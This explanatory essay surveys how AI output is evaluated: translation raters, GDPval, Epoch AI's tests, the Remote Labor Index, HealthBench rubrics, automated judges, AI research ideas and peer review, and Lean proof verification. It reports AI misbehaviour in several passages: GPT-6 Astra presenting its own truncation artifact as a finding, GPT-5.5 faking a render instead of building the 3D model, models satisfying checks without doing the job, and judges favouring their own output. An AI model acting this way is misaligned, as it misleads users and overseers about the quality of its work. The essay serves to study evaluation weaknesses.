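Popov and colleagues tested how much the choice of rater still matters. They took English texts from WMT's 2024 competition with eight Russian versions of each, one by a human translator and seven by the top systems. They compared the official ratings with those of two new groups. Native Russian speakers with advanced English used the same ESA protocol as WMT, while 13 professional translators scored accuracy and fluency separately and rated each error's severity from 1 to 5.

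| | WMT raters | Bilingual raters | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per passage | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per passage | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Distinct quality groups among the eight versions | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Place of the human translation | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |

Scores in the last two rows are out of 100, and the professionals' scores are the average of accuracy and fluency. WMT's raters could hardly tell seven of the eight versions apart, while the slower groups found clear differences. The groups in the first two columns followed the same protocol, so the instructions can't explain the gap between their results. The bilingual raters had to meet stricter requirements and took about four times as long, but the experiment can't show which mattered more.

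More marks don't necessarily mean more real errors, and Popov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective measure of whether an annotation is correct. The bilingual raters found 52% of the errors that the professionals marked, and the professionals found 65% of the bilingual raters' errors. WMT's raters found 21% of the professionals' errors, fewer than either of two automatic tools (33% and 44%). Some human raters are therefore easy to match, which helps explain how a metric can do so. However, the percentages don't penalise false alarms, so a tool that highlighted the whole text would score 100%.

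The professionals' ratings also show why people disagree about parity. The human translation came third for accuracy, with 80.8 points against 83.7 for the best machine, made by the company Dubformer, but first for fluency, with 87.1 against Dubformer's 84.1. In 2018, professional raters who saw whole documents had preferred the human translation for both accuracy and fluency. Better raters and more context therefore still reveal real differences, but these no longer all favour the human translation.

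With equal weights, the human translation scores less than a tenth of a point higher than Dubformer's. It stays ahead only if fluency makes up more than about 49% of the total. WMT's instructions base the ESA score mainly on how much of the meaning is preserved, which favours the machine. A publisher of novels would probably give fluency more weight and prefer the human version, while a manufacturer choosing between these two for safety instructions should use the machine's. Even a skilled rater cannot decide which weighting is correct without knowing what the translation is for.

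## Professional work compared blind with an expert's

Work by lawyers, nurses and accountants can be accurate but badly presented, or well presented but inaccurate, and outsiders can rarely weigh accuracy against presentation. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts from the same occupation judge the work. When OpenAI published it in September 2025, the best model matched or beat a human professional in just under half of comparisons. By April 2026 the best model did so in about 85%, and the comparison had become much less useful.

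### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations, including accountants, software developers and nurses. OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American economic output. Among the occupations in each sector that consist mainly of computer work, it picked those with the largest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

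OpenAI released 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation, and based its published comparisons on these. The average task takes a professional almost seven hours. Another expert then reads the request and the files and ranks the unlabelled deliverables, which takes over an hour per comparison. The researchers generated three outputs per task from each model and had three experts grade each output. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly a year of full-time work for one grader.

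The large number of comparisons makes the results look more precise than they are. All nine comparisons on a task use the same human deliverable, so one weak piece of human work can give a model nine easy wins. The result for any single occupation depends on just five tasks.

### Could graders recognise the AI, and did they agree?

Graders could sometimes have worked out which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left style and content alone. Leaving the style alone was reasonable, since it is part of what a client pays for. But the Swedish clinicians overwhelmingly preferred replies they believed an expert had written, so professionals who recognise an AI's work might also rate it lower for that reason.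 Asking graders to guess the source after ranking the deliverables would show how well the blinding worked.

To measure agreement, the researchers scored each verdict as 1 if the model won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human won:

agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

Agreement between pairs of experts averaged 70.8%. Agreement between the experts and an automated grader that OpenAI built from GPT-5 averaged 65.7%. Two graders who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time on average, so the experts were about 21 points above chance and the automated grader about 16.

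Disagreement between experts also limits how high a win rate can go. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each expert finds it independently with the same probability. Two experts would agree 71% of the time if each were right about 82% of the time. A model that beat the human on every task would win only about 82% of comparisons. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and GDPval counts ties in the model's favour, so 82% is not a strict limit, but a win rate in the eighties may already be close to the highest that any model could get from graders like these.

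### From 47.6% to 84.9%

The table shows how often each model won or tied. The later figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Model | Published | Wins or ties against the human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | April 2026 | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 82.3% |
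| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The rise is far too large to be noise, but the differences among the top models could be, because with 220 tasks the standard error of each rate is perhaps two points. OpenAI's early testers found GPT-5.5 Pro significantly more accurate, complete and useful than GPT-5.4 Pro, especially in business, law, education and data science, yet the two models differ by only 0.3 points on GDPval. Testers quoted in a launch announcement are unlikely to be neutral, but if they were right, GDPval no longer registers improvements that professionals notice.

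Part of the rise may also come from better presentation. In 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy and lost mainly because of its formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told the model to look at its finished pages before submitting them. The prompt removed the squares, cut the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%, and raised the win rate by five points. A client would value that improvement, but it doesn't show that the model got better at law or finance.

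### What a high win rate hides

A report slightly better than the expert's and one vastly better each count as one win, so once a model usually wins, its win rate is a poor measure of how far ahead it is.

It also doesn't show how bad the remaining losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's losses. In roughly half of cases, the new expert judged the work usable but weaker than the human's. In 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better after all. About 29% were rated "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% rated "catastrophic", which means that using the work could do serious harm, for example through a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

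GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, and about 3% of those losses were catastrophic, so nearly 2% of all its deliverables were catastrophic. GPT-5.5 lost 15%. If 3% of its losses were also catastrophic, about one in 220 of its deliverables would be catastrophic. But if GPT-5.5 fixed only the milder faults and still produced catastrophic work as often as GPT-5 did, such work would make up about 12% of its losses. Its win-or-tie rate would be 84.9% in both cases, but the difference between them matters more to a hospital or a bank than that rate does.

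The severity check covered only work that had lost. A deliverable that won because it looked thorough could contain a dangerous mistake that the graders missed, and nobody would have examined it again.

Missed mistakes also affect GDPval's estimates of how much time AI saves. In the simplest estimate, an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

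An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than a person, but with a win rate of 39%, the whole process, including review and redoing failed attempts, was only 1.12 times faster. With a win rate of 84.9% and GPT-5's working time, the process would be about 2.3 times faster, and reviewing would take more than 60% of the time. The pressure to review quickly would grow as mistakes became rarer and harder to find. The formula assumes that reviewers make no errors, so a careless reviewer would appear to save time.

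### Choosing a stronger reference

Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated that models might start to beat the experts. They argued that GDPval has no upper limit, because researchers can compare a model's work with that of increasingly strong models rather than with the human deliverable.

Comparing models directly with each other would make them much easier to rank. Detecting the gap between 83.0% and 84.9% by comparing each model with a human would take about 11,700 independent judgments in total. Under the Bradley–Terry formula that arenas use, and ignoring ties, those two rates imply that the stronger model would win about 53.5% of direct comparisons, which would take about 1,600 judgments to detect.

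Comparing models only with each other would turn GDPval into an arena with expert voters. A win would mean only that one model's work looked better than another's, so the result would no longer show how AI compares with people. Graders would also have to notice finer differences, which might not be the important ones.

AI output can also be compared with the work of human experts who use AI. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) compared the open model GLM 5.2 with experts who worked alone and experts who used AI on GDPval's tasks. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the unassisted experts about twice as often as it did the assisted ones. The assisted experts also took about 23% less time than those who worked alone. The comparison with assisted experts is more useful to an employer whose staff already use chatbots. However, like a machine translation corrected by a person, an assisted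 expert's work depends partly on which model was used, so it will become outdated as a reference when that model does.

These results came from an AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), but with so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. The drop in GLM 5.2's success is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is uncertain.

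### Epoch AI's standard for employees

Another option is to ask whether the AI's work is good enough to use, rather than whether it is better than a person's. Epoch AI tried this with its own work in October 2026, when it gave six models 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help.

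Epoch then checked the work against the requirements it sets for employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand over a task.

Newer models did no better on that final criterion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models met the contractor standard in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

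In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader could easily accept that conclusion from a well-written report unless they checked the experiment's settings.

Epoch's result is limited because the tasks come from one small organisation with a particular house style, which also set the standard and marked the work. How demanding that standard is depends on how an employee's first draft would score. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Dropping solved tasks is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it means that "no model passed any task" is partly a result of how Epoch chose the tasks.

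### How both results can be right

GDPval judges a model's work relative to an expert's, while Epoch applies an absolute standard. Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements, and an expert's version meets 15 while a model's meets 17. The model wins the blind comparison, but a manager would send both versions back. Conversely, if both versions meet all 20 requirements but the expert's is more elegant, the model loses even though its version is usable.

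An average score on a rubric can also be high while hardly any work passes. If a model meets each of 20 requirements 82% of the time, independently, it meets all of them in about 2% of attempts. If it meets each one 99% of the time, it meets all of them in 82% of attempts. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, but the arithmetic helps explain how Fable 5.2 could average 82% and pass nothing. It also suggests that models could go from failing nearly every task to passing most of them after a fairly modest improvement in quality.

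Absolute standards can drift, as those of Arena's voters did. Having new graders mark saved examples of accepted and rejected work would help keep the standard steady.

The two tests also differ in how much context they give the model. GDPval's requests contain nearly all the context a model needs, while the models in Epoch's test had to find much of it themselves. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out what was missing.

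The choice of tasks can matter even more than the choice of standard, so a claim that a model "matches professionals" means little without a list of the tasks. Like GDPval, the Remote Labor Index counts how often human judges rate a model's work as at least as good as a professional's. It uses freelance projects such as animation, architecture and 3D design, which often require specialised software, and the judges ask whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 met that standard on 6.3% of projects, compared with 84.9% on GDPval. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 15.8%, up from 2.5% for the leader when the index began.

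### Rubrics and HealthBench

Epoch's list of requirements is a rubric, which breaks a standard into specific criteria and scores each one separately. HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, uses rubrics to assess replies in 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. The score for a reply is:

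score = total points of the criteria it meets / total of the positive points available

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever. The criteria and replies here are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical care now | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why fever is dangerous at this age | +5 | Yes | No |
| Asks how the parent took the temperature | +3 | No | Yes |
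| Suggests giving ibuprofen at home | −8 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 7/18 = 39% | 13/18 = 72% |

A rater might prefer reply A for its fuller explanation and overlook the ibuprofen, which is unsuitable for a baby that young. A grader using the rubric has to check for it. The physicians set the criteria in advance, so a persuasive reply can't change them.

The 262 physicians on the project wrote more than 48,000 different criteria. Having physicians apply them all to every new model's replies would be impractical, so OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each criterion. Arora and colleagues checked its decisions on a small set of widely applicable criteria and found that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that a model can apply a clear criterion, but it can't show whether the physician who wrote a criterion for a specific conversation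 made a mistake or left something out.

Translators who annotate errors can mark any fault they notice, but a rubric covers only faults that somebody foresaw. If reply B had recommended a drug that conflicted with the baby's other medicine, and no criterion covered that conflict, its score would still be 72%.

Arora and colleagues also tested whether physicians could still improve on the models' replies. They asked physicians to write the best possible reply to a conversation. Some worked without AI, while others could start from replies by OpenAI's models of September 2024 or April 2025. The physicians improved on the 2024 replies but, on average, not on the 2025 ones.

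This could mean that the physicians had nothing useful to add, or that the rubrics didn't reward what they added. A physician who deletes a needless paragraph gains points only if the paragraph contained something the rubric penalises, and loses points if it met a positive criterion, even though real patients may well prefer the shorter reply. Physicians also don't usually write long chat messages, so the experiment tested an unfamiliar skill as well as medical knowledge.

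Even if physicians can't improve a model's typical reply, they can still help evaluate it. Stating that a reply must mention emergency care takes less skill than writing an excellent reply. But if the best models know things the physicians don't, the physicians' criteria will leave those things out, and a rubric may then penalise a correct answer that its author didn't expect.

### Automated graders and their own work

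Automated graders are attractive because a year of expert time per model is expensive, but they tend to do best on easy comparisons, where they are least needed. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their grader agreed with experts most often about weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If a weak model loses 87.5% of comparisons, two graders who each picked the human's work at random that often would agree 78% of the time. If a model instead wins 85% of comparisons, random graders who matched that rate would agree about 75% of the time, more than the experts did in 2025. An agreement rate therefore needs the rate expected by chance beside it.

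The Center for AI Safety built a more elaborate judge for the Remote Labor Index. It opens both deliverables in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its threshold on older models until it accepted roughly 3% of projects, about the same share as people had. They then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the automated judge |
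|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

People rejected at least about two thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects that the automated judge accepted. The judge still ranked the models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. A developer could use it to see whether a new model had improved, but not to decide whether the model's work was ready for clients.

One of GPT-5.5's architecture projects shows how such a judge can go wrong. The task called for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen model and produced an attractive picture separately with an image generator. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry. An AI judge that has trouble operating the software is likely to miss the same problems an AI worker fails to fix.

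Models can also favour their own work, a bias known as self-preference. GDPval's automated grader agreed less with experts when it graded stronger OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence of self-preference. Lower agreement alone doesn't prove favouritism, because the grader could be scoring those models too high or too low. Hong reports more direct evidence from Epoch's test, in which the models preferred their own output to better human work.

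Measuring self-preference requires human verdicts on the same outputs, since a model that ranks its own work first may be right. Suppose human experts give models X and Y a win rate of 50% each against the same human work. When X judges the same comparisons, it gives itself 62% and Y 54%. The four extra points for Y suggest that X overrates AI work in general, and that the other eight points in its own score are self-preference.

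Using a judge from another company can reduce this bias but won't remove a preference that most models share. It also helps to have a different agent check the work. The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents overrated their own deliverables, so it had a second agent inspect them as a demanding client would and return them for revision, which improved the work. People still made the final judgments. The errors on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 show why people should keep grading at least a sample from each new model, since a judge calibrated on older failures may not recognise new ones.

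### Work that code can check

A program can check the results of some professional tasks without judging their quality. If an agent reconciles a company's invoices, code can compare the final balance with the correct one and confirm that the agent changed no other records. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, uses this kind of check. According to The College Fix, it has more than 1,500 tasks from experts in 55 occupations, including finance, law and manufacturing. Every leading agent in the published test, including Claude Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest tier. Those scores predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

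A grader written in code can apply the same standard to every new model, and its scores aren't affected by fatigue, a preference for its own style or an attractive layout. But the agent must not be able to find the answers. For each run of its business tasks, the analyst firm Signal65 generates a new environment and a matching answer key, which it keeps where the agent can't access it. The new environment also stops a model from succeeding because it saw the answers in training.

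The main weakness is that somebody has to turn the job into checks beforehand, and a model can satisfy the checks without doing the job. The programs that Wen and colleagues' model learned to write passed two simple tests and failed others. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture would pass a check that the image file existed and had the right dimensions. A better check would render the submitted 3D model and compare the result with the picture. Code can do that, but only if the person writing the test anticipated the trick. A human still has to judge other parts of the job, such as whether a client would like the bathroom.

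## Research ideas, papers and proofs

Scientists mostly judge research by reading it, and they often disagree even about human work. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, that figure would have been 75%. The committees recognised quality to some extent, but acceptance by one committee was weak evidence of it.

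Language models can now write proposals and papers that read well whether or not the research is sound. To judge the substance, researchers have carried out proposed studies, rated individual criticisms of papers and, in mathematics, used computers to verify every step of a proof.

### Ideas judged on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language-technology researchers, most of them PhD students, to propose a new way of prompting language models. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them. They rated the agent's ideas as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. Ratings of feasibility and overall quality did not differ significantly.

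The blinding was more thorough than in GDPval, where graders could sometimes recognise a model by its style. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style, and one of the researchers checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts then identified the source only 50% of the time.

The ratings were less reliable. When the researchers used half the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with them 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement scores (0.85) and hardly at all with feasibility scores (0.10), so reviewers may have rewarded ideas that would be exciting if they worked. The human ideas were also fairly ordinary. Most writers thought of theirs on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their ideas in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

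The agent generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were not near-duplicates. The reviewers each saw only a few ideas, so they could not tell how often the agent repeated itself.

### Carrying the ideas out

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of these ideas. Each researcher chose preferred topics and was randomly assigned an idea. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. Over three months, each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing which ideas were the AI's.

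| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but finished lower on all four. None of the final differences is significant when each project counts once, so the study does not show that the human ideas were better. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further, with their overall score dropping by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas. A harsher second panel would have lowered both groups' scores, so the relevant figure is the difference between the two drops, 1.35 points (p = 0.004).

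Luck may account for part of that difference. The AI ideas in this study had scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, while those in the original study averaged about 5.5. The human ideas had scored 4.8, slightly below their original average of 5.1. Reviewers agree so little that an unusually high score is partly chance and will tend to fall on a second reading. If these departures from average were entirely chance, they would account for about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference in how far the AI and human effectiveness scores fell, leaving about 1 point unexplained.

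### Why the AI ideas lost more

Reviewers of the written proposals often assumed that the method would work. One thought an AI idea would make a paper worthy of any conference if the experiments succeeded. After the experiments, reviewers could see, for instance, that an elaborate method for making a chatbot empathetic hardly improved on a basic prompt. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

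The AI's proposals seem to have gained more from this benefit of the doubt. Some were also too ambitious. To save time and money, the researchers replaced planned evaluations by people with automatic scoring in six of the AI's proposals and none of the human ones. A reviewer had praised one of the dropped evaluations, a study with native speakers of several languages, as a possible major contribution. But the result was still there when Si and colleagues removed all six proposals, so unrealistic plans explain only a little of the gap. Most of it seems to reflect weaknesses that were hard to see before anyone ran the experiments.

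The ideas came from a 2024 model and concerned only prompting, so the scores are weak evidence about the ideas of current models. The problem with judging ideas before they are carried out probably applies more widely, because scores given before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases.

### What execution costs and who does it

Reviewing a written idea cost about $50, at $25 per review. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, wages, bonuses and reviews for the second study come to about $123,000, or $2,850 per idea, before computing costs. Few evaluators can afford that, and the cost would be far higher in fields where an experiment takes years.

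A project's result also depends on who carries it out. Random assignment balances the two groups on average, but with 19 people in one and 24 in the other, chance differences remain. The people who worked on AI ideas knew their topics slightly better and had a median of 118 citations, compared with 36 in the other group. They also worked 17% fewer hours. These differences could push the scores in either direction. Reviewers gave the two groups nearly identical marks for code quality and for following the original idea, which suggests that uneven effort was not the main cause of the results.

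Dropouts are another concern, because 66 people started and only 43 finished. One stopped because the assigned idea was too vague, and the rest gave personal reasons, though a discouraging project may make people more likely to quit for such reasons.

Having several people carry out each idea would separate the effect of the idea from the effect of the person, but it would multiply the cost. Si and colleagues hope that AI agents will eventually carry out the ideas instead. An agent could run every idea several times under the same conditions, though researchers would need to check that it did not execute AI-written ideas better than human ones.

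The researchers also had to stick to a method they had not chosen, although scientists normally revise an idea when early results are disappointing. The study therefore tested the ideas as written, and some weak ideas could still have led to good research if they had been revised.

### Judging criticisms one at a time

Kim and colleagues took 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, along with their published human reviews, and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms. They first judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and for those that were at least marginally significant, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

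As with a rubric, narrow judgments like these are easier to check than a general impression. When Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air pollution paper for not correcting a known bias in climate models, the scientist could point to the seven or eight lines that described the correction.

The table's last column shows the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

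| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. A single overall score would have hidden that trade-off.

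GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is partly due to the instructions. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to support each with quotations, while human reviewers wrote as many as they liked and included minor points. In total, the best human reviewers made about twice as many criticisms as GPT-5.2 that met all three standards. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human's for 48.6% of papers.

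The scientists also probably knew which reviews came from AI, since the survey asked them to compare AI reviewers with human ones and the AI's criticisms had a distinctive format. Two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time, which is only modestly better than chance. The reported kappa of 0.28 implies that they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, because they called most criticisms correct.

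The scientists' comments suggest that AI reviewers are useful because they read the submitted code, which one scientist admitted to rarely doing for lack of time, and check statistical assumptions. But the AI reviewers often misjudged what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2, for example, faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing details that the laboratory CERN keeps internal.

An AI reviewer raised 27% of a given human reviewer's points, about the same as a second human did (26%), and about a quarter of the AI's criticisms had no human counterpart. But pairs of criticisms from two different models made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs from two humans. Three AI reviewers would therefore give an author much less variety than three people, even if each AI review were better than a typical human one.

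### AI-written papers in peer review

Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences to show that their systems can do research. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One received scores high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned.

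This shows that an AI-written paper can satisfy reviewers, but not how often, because the company chose which papers to submit and workshops accept a larger share of submissions than main conferences do. Si and colleagues similarly say that the field relies on automatic judges and occasional "cherry-picked" submissions. To get informative results, researchers would have to submit every paper a system produces, or a random sample, alongside human papers. They would also have to check accepted papers afterwards, because NeurIPS's experiments show how much acceptance depends on which committee reads a paper.

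The true acceptance rate has become harder to observe. Authors have a reason to hide AI use when a conference may reject papers that a detector flags, as NeurIPS did in one track in 2026. AI is also used to review papers. Kim and colleagues report that the AAAI conference ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 main-track submissions for 2026. If AI reviewers rate AI prose more highly, as some automated graders do, papers could benefit from an AI's style without being better research.

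### What Lean checks

In mathematics, a computer can check a result without relying on readers to judge the paper. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, as the most popular tool for this among mathematicians. Lean's library, Mathlib, contains a large body of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

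A small part of Lean called the kernel checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. The kernel is the only part that users have to trust, as lecture notes from MIT explain. The kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and however long it is or persuasive it sounds.

A theorem's statement is separate from its proof. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A careless Lean version reads:

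∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, ℕ includes zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but will never accept a proof of it.

Errors that make a statement too easy are more dangerous. The twin prime conjecture is that beyond every number there are two primes that differ by 2. If a translator left out "beyond every number", the primes 3 and 5 would prove the statement. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, and someone who read only the theorem's name would think the conjecture had been proved.

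### Testing the 2026 results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. Sign errors are easy to miss in a long calculation, but the proof checker Lean is good at catching them. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the withdrawn ones did not.

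A paper can have Lean code even though Lean has not checked its main result. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with code, the code did not state the main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything.

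Buzzard recommends asking whether the formal statement matches the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. Soon afterwards, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude and is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) answered yes to all four questions and certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

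The statement was the easiest part to trust because it was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore could not have shaped it to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's version of the theorem. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, so nobody had to read the 17 million lines of code to establish that the theorem is true. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes a log of these tests, which covers all 175,187 modules of the code and lists only Lean's three standard axioms.

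Several checkers were necessary because a kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, a repository produced with AI help contained a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, and an outdated version of the main independent checker accepted it because of a different bug. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) reports that Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report. Lean now includes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). That proof assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent, and it can't rule out bugs in the compiler. Con-ron, a version of the kernel in another programming language, reduces the risk from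 compiler bugs. Con-leche and con-ron both accepted the Riemann proof.

### What people still have to judge

Few theorems have a statement that experts vetted years earlier. One recent project needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to state the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. Evaluating such results still relies on unreliable human raters, though on a smaller scale, because a person has to read thousands of lines and notice if one definition is subtly wrong.

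People also have to inspect the assumptions. A proof can add its own axioms, even one that asserts the theorem itself. The mathematician Terence Tao warns that extra axioms or a subtly wrong statement can make an AI-written Lean certificate worthless. Lean lists the axioms on request, but deciding whether to accept an unusual one takes expertise. So does noticing that a theorem's conditions can never all be true at once, in which case the theorem applies to nothing.

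A correct Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up, and finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean check doesn't verify the written argument, which most mathematicians will try to learn from.

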